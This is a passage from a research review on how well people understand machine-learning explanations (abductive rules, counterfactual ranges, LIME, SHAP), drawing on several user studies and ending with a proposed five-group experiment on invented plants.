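Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of simplifying a rule. Participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each with six attributes. For each kind of plant, they saw two examples with explanations, such as why a flower has a scent, and then classified six new plants without help. The researchers compared four versions of the explanations:

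- the full explanation;
- one without details that were the same for every plant in the task, such as spiky leaves;
- one that grouped values with the same effect, such as "water or mud" for the habitat;
- one that did both.

People were more accurate with grouping than with the full explanation (p = 0.009), and also with grouping and removal combined (p = 0.016), but not with removal alone. According to the paper, removal saves effort, but only the group with both changes was significantly faster than the group with the full explanation. None of the changes affected confidence.

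This result weakly supports the objection about length and gives better support for widening explanations. Removing a detail that never varies resembles the effect of constraints on an abductive explanation, and grouping values resembles how an inflated explanation handles categories. The result suggests that a rule with broader conditions may help people more than one with fewer conditions.

But the evidence is thin. The overall test for accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the removal group had 15 people while the group with both changes had 44. The paper gives a total of 99 participants, but its group sizes add up to 97. The full explanations had only about six conditions, so the experiment can't show what happens with dozens. Saribatur and colleagues suggest that their full explanations may already have been short enough.

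Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, argue that minimal explanations often contain too few features for people to judge a model. Their method instead shows a sequence of sufficient explanations, from the whole input down to a small part of it, each contained in the one before. In their user study, many participants could use the explanations to identify which model had classified a handwritten digit.

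But "sufficient" is a weaker condition in that work than in an abductive explanation, because the method only checks that the model gives the same class when the omitted features are reduced or set to zero, not for all their possible values. One of the methods it is compared with deletes words from a text as long as the class stays the same. It deleted every word of a post about a relaxation device, which the model had assigned to a forum on cars, because the model also assigned the empty text to that forum. Abductive explanations are much less likely to be too short in this way. Their features can still be presented in sequence, for example by ranking those in a linear classifier's explanation.

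Evidence on contrastive explanations, which are usually shorter, is also mixed. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions, distinguishes whether people prefer such explanations from whether they work. It cites a study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

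*Features of Explainability* (2022) cites another experiment in which contrastive rules, more than contrastive examples, helped people find the feature that decided a system's output. So the form of an explanation and the question people are asked may matter as much as the explanation's length.

### Whether ranges work better than single values

The best evidence on narrowness comes from the study VanNostrand and colleagues presented in 2024. They showed 252 people a series of rejected loan applications with four features each, and explained how each application could have succeeded. Half the participants saw a single value for every feature, while the others saw a range for every feature and a guarantee that the model would approve any application within those ranges. An inflated explanation gives the same kind of guarantee, but for the decision the applicant got instead of the one the applicant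 wants.

Participants answered twelve questions, four of each type:

- Which of three changes is most likely to get this application approved?
- Will the model approve this new application?
- Which feature of an approved application, if it changed slightly, would most likely lead to rejection?

The region group got 9.2 questions right on average and the point group 5.5. Random guessing would get about four right if the last type of question offered all four features as answers, so the single points may have helped very little. The region group did better on each type of question. Regions also raised participants' ratings of their own understanding from 13.5 to 18.3 out of 25. Participants understood the explanations equally well as tables, sentences or charts, but they were about two minutes faster with charts than with sentences.

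In this study, unlike in Hase and Bansal's, people who felt they understood the model also tended to answer correctly. This may be partly because the analysis pooled the two groups, and the region group scored higher on both measures.

A region contains more information than a point, and many of the questions asked for that extra information. The test is fair because an applicant would ask the same things. But every explanation covered all four features, so the study did not measure the effect of explanation length. It also lacked comparison groups given LIME, SHAP or no explanation.

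Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, assigned 236 people to a control group that saw no explanation or to groups that saw feature importance scores, single counterfactual points or counterfactual intervals. Participants first estimated house prices using a model's prediction and any explanation they were given. The interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than the control group's, while the other two groups' were not. The paper reports no significant differences between the types of explanation, so its data don't support its conclusion that intervals are superior to the other explanations.

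Next, participants predicted the model's output for new houses without seeing an explanation, and all the groups did about equally well. Finally, they chose between the model's prediction and their own estimate. The interval group chose the model more often than the control group, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. VanNostrand and colleagues left the explanation on the screen, so people could check whether an application fell inside the ranges. Röber and colleagues removed it before asking what people had learned about the model. Ranges seem to help people use an explanation while they can see it, but there is little evidence so far that they teach people how the model works in general. Someone who wants to know whether a decision applies to their own case only needs to be able to use the explanation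 in front of them.

### Hard cases and wrong conclusions

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP in a study of 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. The model used five features to sort homes into three price classes. Participants in a trial run had relied on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

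Overall, people understood the two methods about equally well. But the average score for SHAP fell from 8.2 for a home far from the decision boundary, where the model's predicted class changes, to 5.6 for a home close to it. LIME's average was 5.4 for the far home and 6.0 for the close one. The study used only one home of each kind, so something else about the close home may have caused the difference.

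Abductive explanations might have the same problem for a different reason. For a linear classifier, they tend to need more features when the weighted sum is close to the threshold. A reader would get the longest explanations for the closest decisions, which are probably the ones people most often dispute.

Jalali and colleagues also asked participants what the model would predict for two homes it had misclassified. Only 34% of the answers were correct with SHAP and 42% with LIME. After participants saw explanations of other misclassified homes and of counterfactuals, accuracy rose to 52% with SHAP and 65% with LIME. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the questions were about the same two homes. Several LIME users were also confused to read that one home was cheap because F1 was below 0.26 and another because F1 was between 0.26 and 0.36. Two correct inflated explanations can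 differ in the same way.

Even a correct explanation can lead to false conclusions. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it left open. Feature importance scores and pictures of the decision boundary were the easiest to understand, but also the most likely to lead people to accept claims that the explanation didn't support. Participants who made this mistake tended to be overconfident.

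Counterfactuals and descriptions of the model itself were harder to understand but misled fewer people. The study didn't test abductive explanations, but a plain rule is easy to read, so it could well carry the same risk of misleading people. A reader who sees "approved because age is at least 40 and income at least 30" might wrongly infer that the model rejects everyone else, that no other feature ever matters, or that age matters more because it comes first.

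### An application without a user test

In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity in Tech Workplaces*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) applied abductive explanations to a survey of 1,257 people in the technology industry. A neural network used 19 yes-or-no features to predict, with 74% accuracy, whether someone had sought treatment for a mental health problem. They translated the network into a formula, and a program freed the features one at a time, allowing each to be either yes or no.

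In the worked example, the explanation keeps 8 of the 19 features. The person has a family history of mental health problems, knows what benefits the employer provides, and feels comfortable discussing mental health with coworkers and supervisors. The person doesn't know of any wellness programme, doesn't know how to seek help, can't easily take medical leave, and hasn't seen colleagues suffer for having a mental health condition. Together, these answers guarantee the prediction "seeks treatment". The explanation is within Miller's limit of nine, but its eight binary conditions hold for only one in 256 possible inputs.

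The paper also uses the explanations to look for bias. It counts a decision as biased if every abductive explanation for it contains gender. This was true of the decisions for 393 people, or 31%. Bias was more common among predictions that someone would not seek treatment (about 47%) than among the others (about 16%).

Gender is a necessary feature in these decisions. Checking this doesn't need a solver, because running the network twice per person, once for each value of gender, would give the same result. The formal definition clarifies what the check means and shows that it can miss cases where gender matters in combination with other features.

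Sonna and colleagues suggest that their explanations could help clinicians choose models and plan support for employees, but their paper reports no tests with users. Such a test would have to check, among other things, whether readers confuse the reasons for a prediction with the causes of a person's behaviour.

### A test that a team could run

A direct test should use models for which programs can compute every explanation exactly, so that errors in the explanations don't distort the results. A linear classifier and a decision tree with twelve features, each with five possible values, would work. The models could classify invented plants, as in the study by Saribatur and colleagues, so that participants can't rely on prior knowledge. Everyone would see the same plants and predictions, but each group would get a different explanation.

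| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| LIME | Chart of scores |
| SHAP | Chart of exact scores |
| Abductive, exact values | "Height = 4 and stem = 2" |
| Abductive, widened ranges | "Height at least 3 and stem at most 2" |

To test the length objection, the team should choose plants whose smallest abductive explanations have three, six or ten features. Predictions with long explanations may be harder to understand anyway, for example because they are close to the threshold. The control group's results for the same plants show how much of any fall in accuracy is due to the plants rather than the explanations.

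Participants would complete four tasks:

1. Predict the model's output for new plants, half of which meet the conditions of the abductive explanation with ranges. As in Hase and Bansal's study, everyone must answer every question.
2. Predict whether a given change to an explained plant would alter its class.
3. Find a planted fault. One version of the model would rely on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the pot, and participants would have to say whether they trust the model and why.
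4. Judge statements as true, false or impossible to tell from the explanation, as a check for the mistakes that Xuan and colleagues found.

The explanation should stay on the screen for half of the first task and disappear for the other half. This would separate using an explanation from learning about the model. The main measure is accuracy. The team should also record the time taken and participants' confidence in each answer, and ask for ratings only at the end.

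For the first task, the team should report accuracy separately for plants that the rule covers and plants that it doesn't. It can then calculate overall accuracy by weighting each figure by how common those plants are in the data. Without this weighting, how useful a narrow rule appears would depend on which test cases the team chose.

A study with about 83 people per group, or 415 in all, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points between two groups. This assumes that individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points and that there are five planned comparisons, each with a significance threshold of 0.01. These could compare the group shown ranges with each of the other four groups, and the group shown exact values with the control group.

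The objections lead to different predictions, which the team should write down before collecting data. If length is the problem, the abductive groups' lead over the control group should shrink as the explanations grow from three features to ten. If narrowness is the problem, their lead should be large for the plants a rule covers and close to zero for the rest, and the group with widened ranges should be more accurate overall than the other abductive group.
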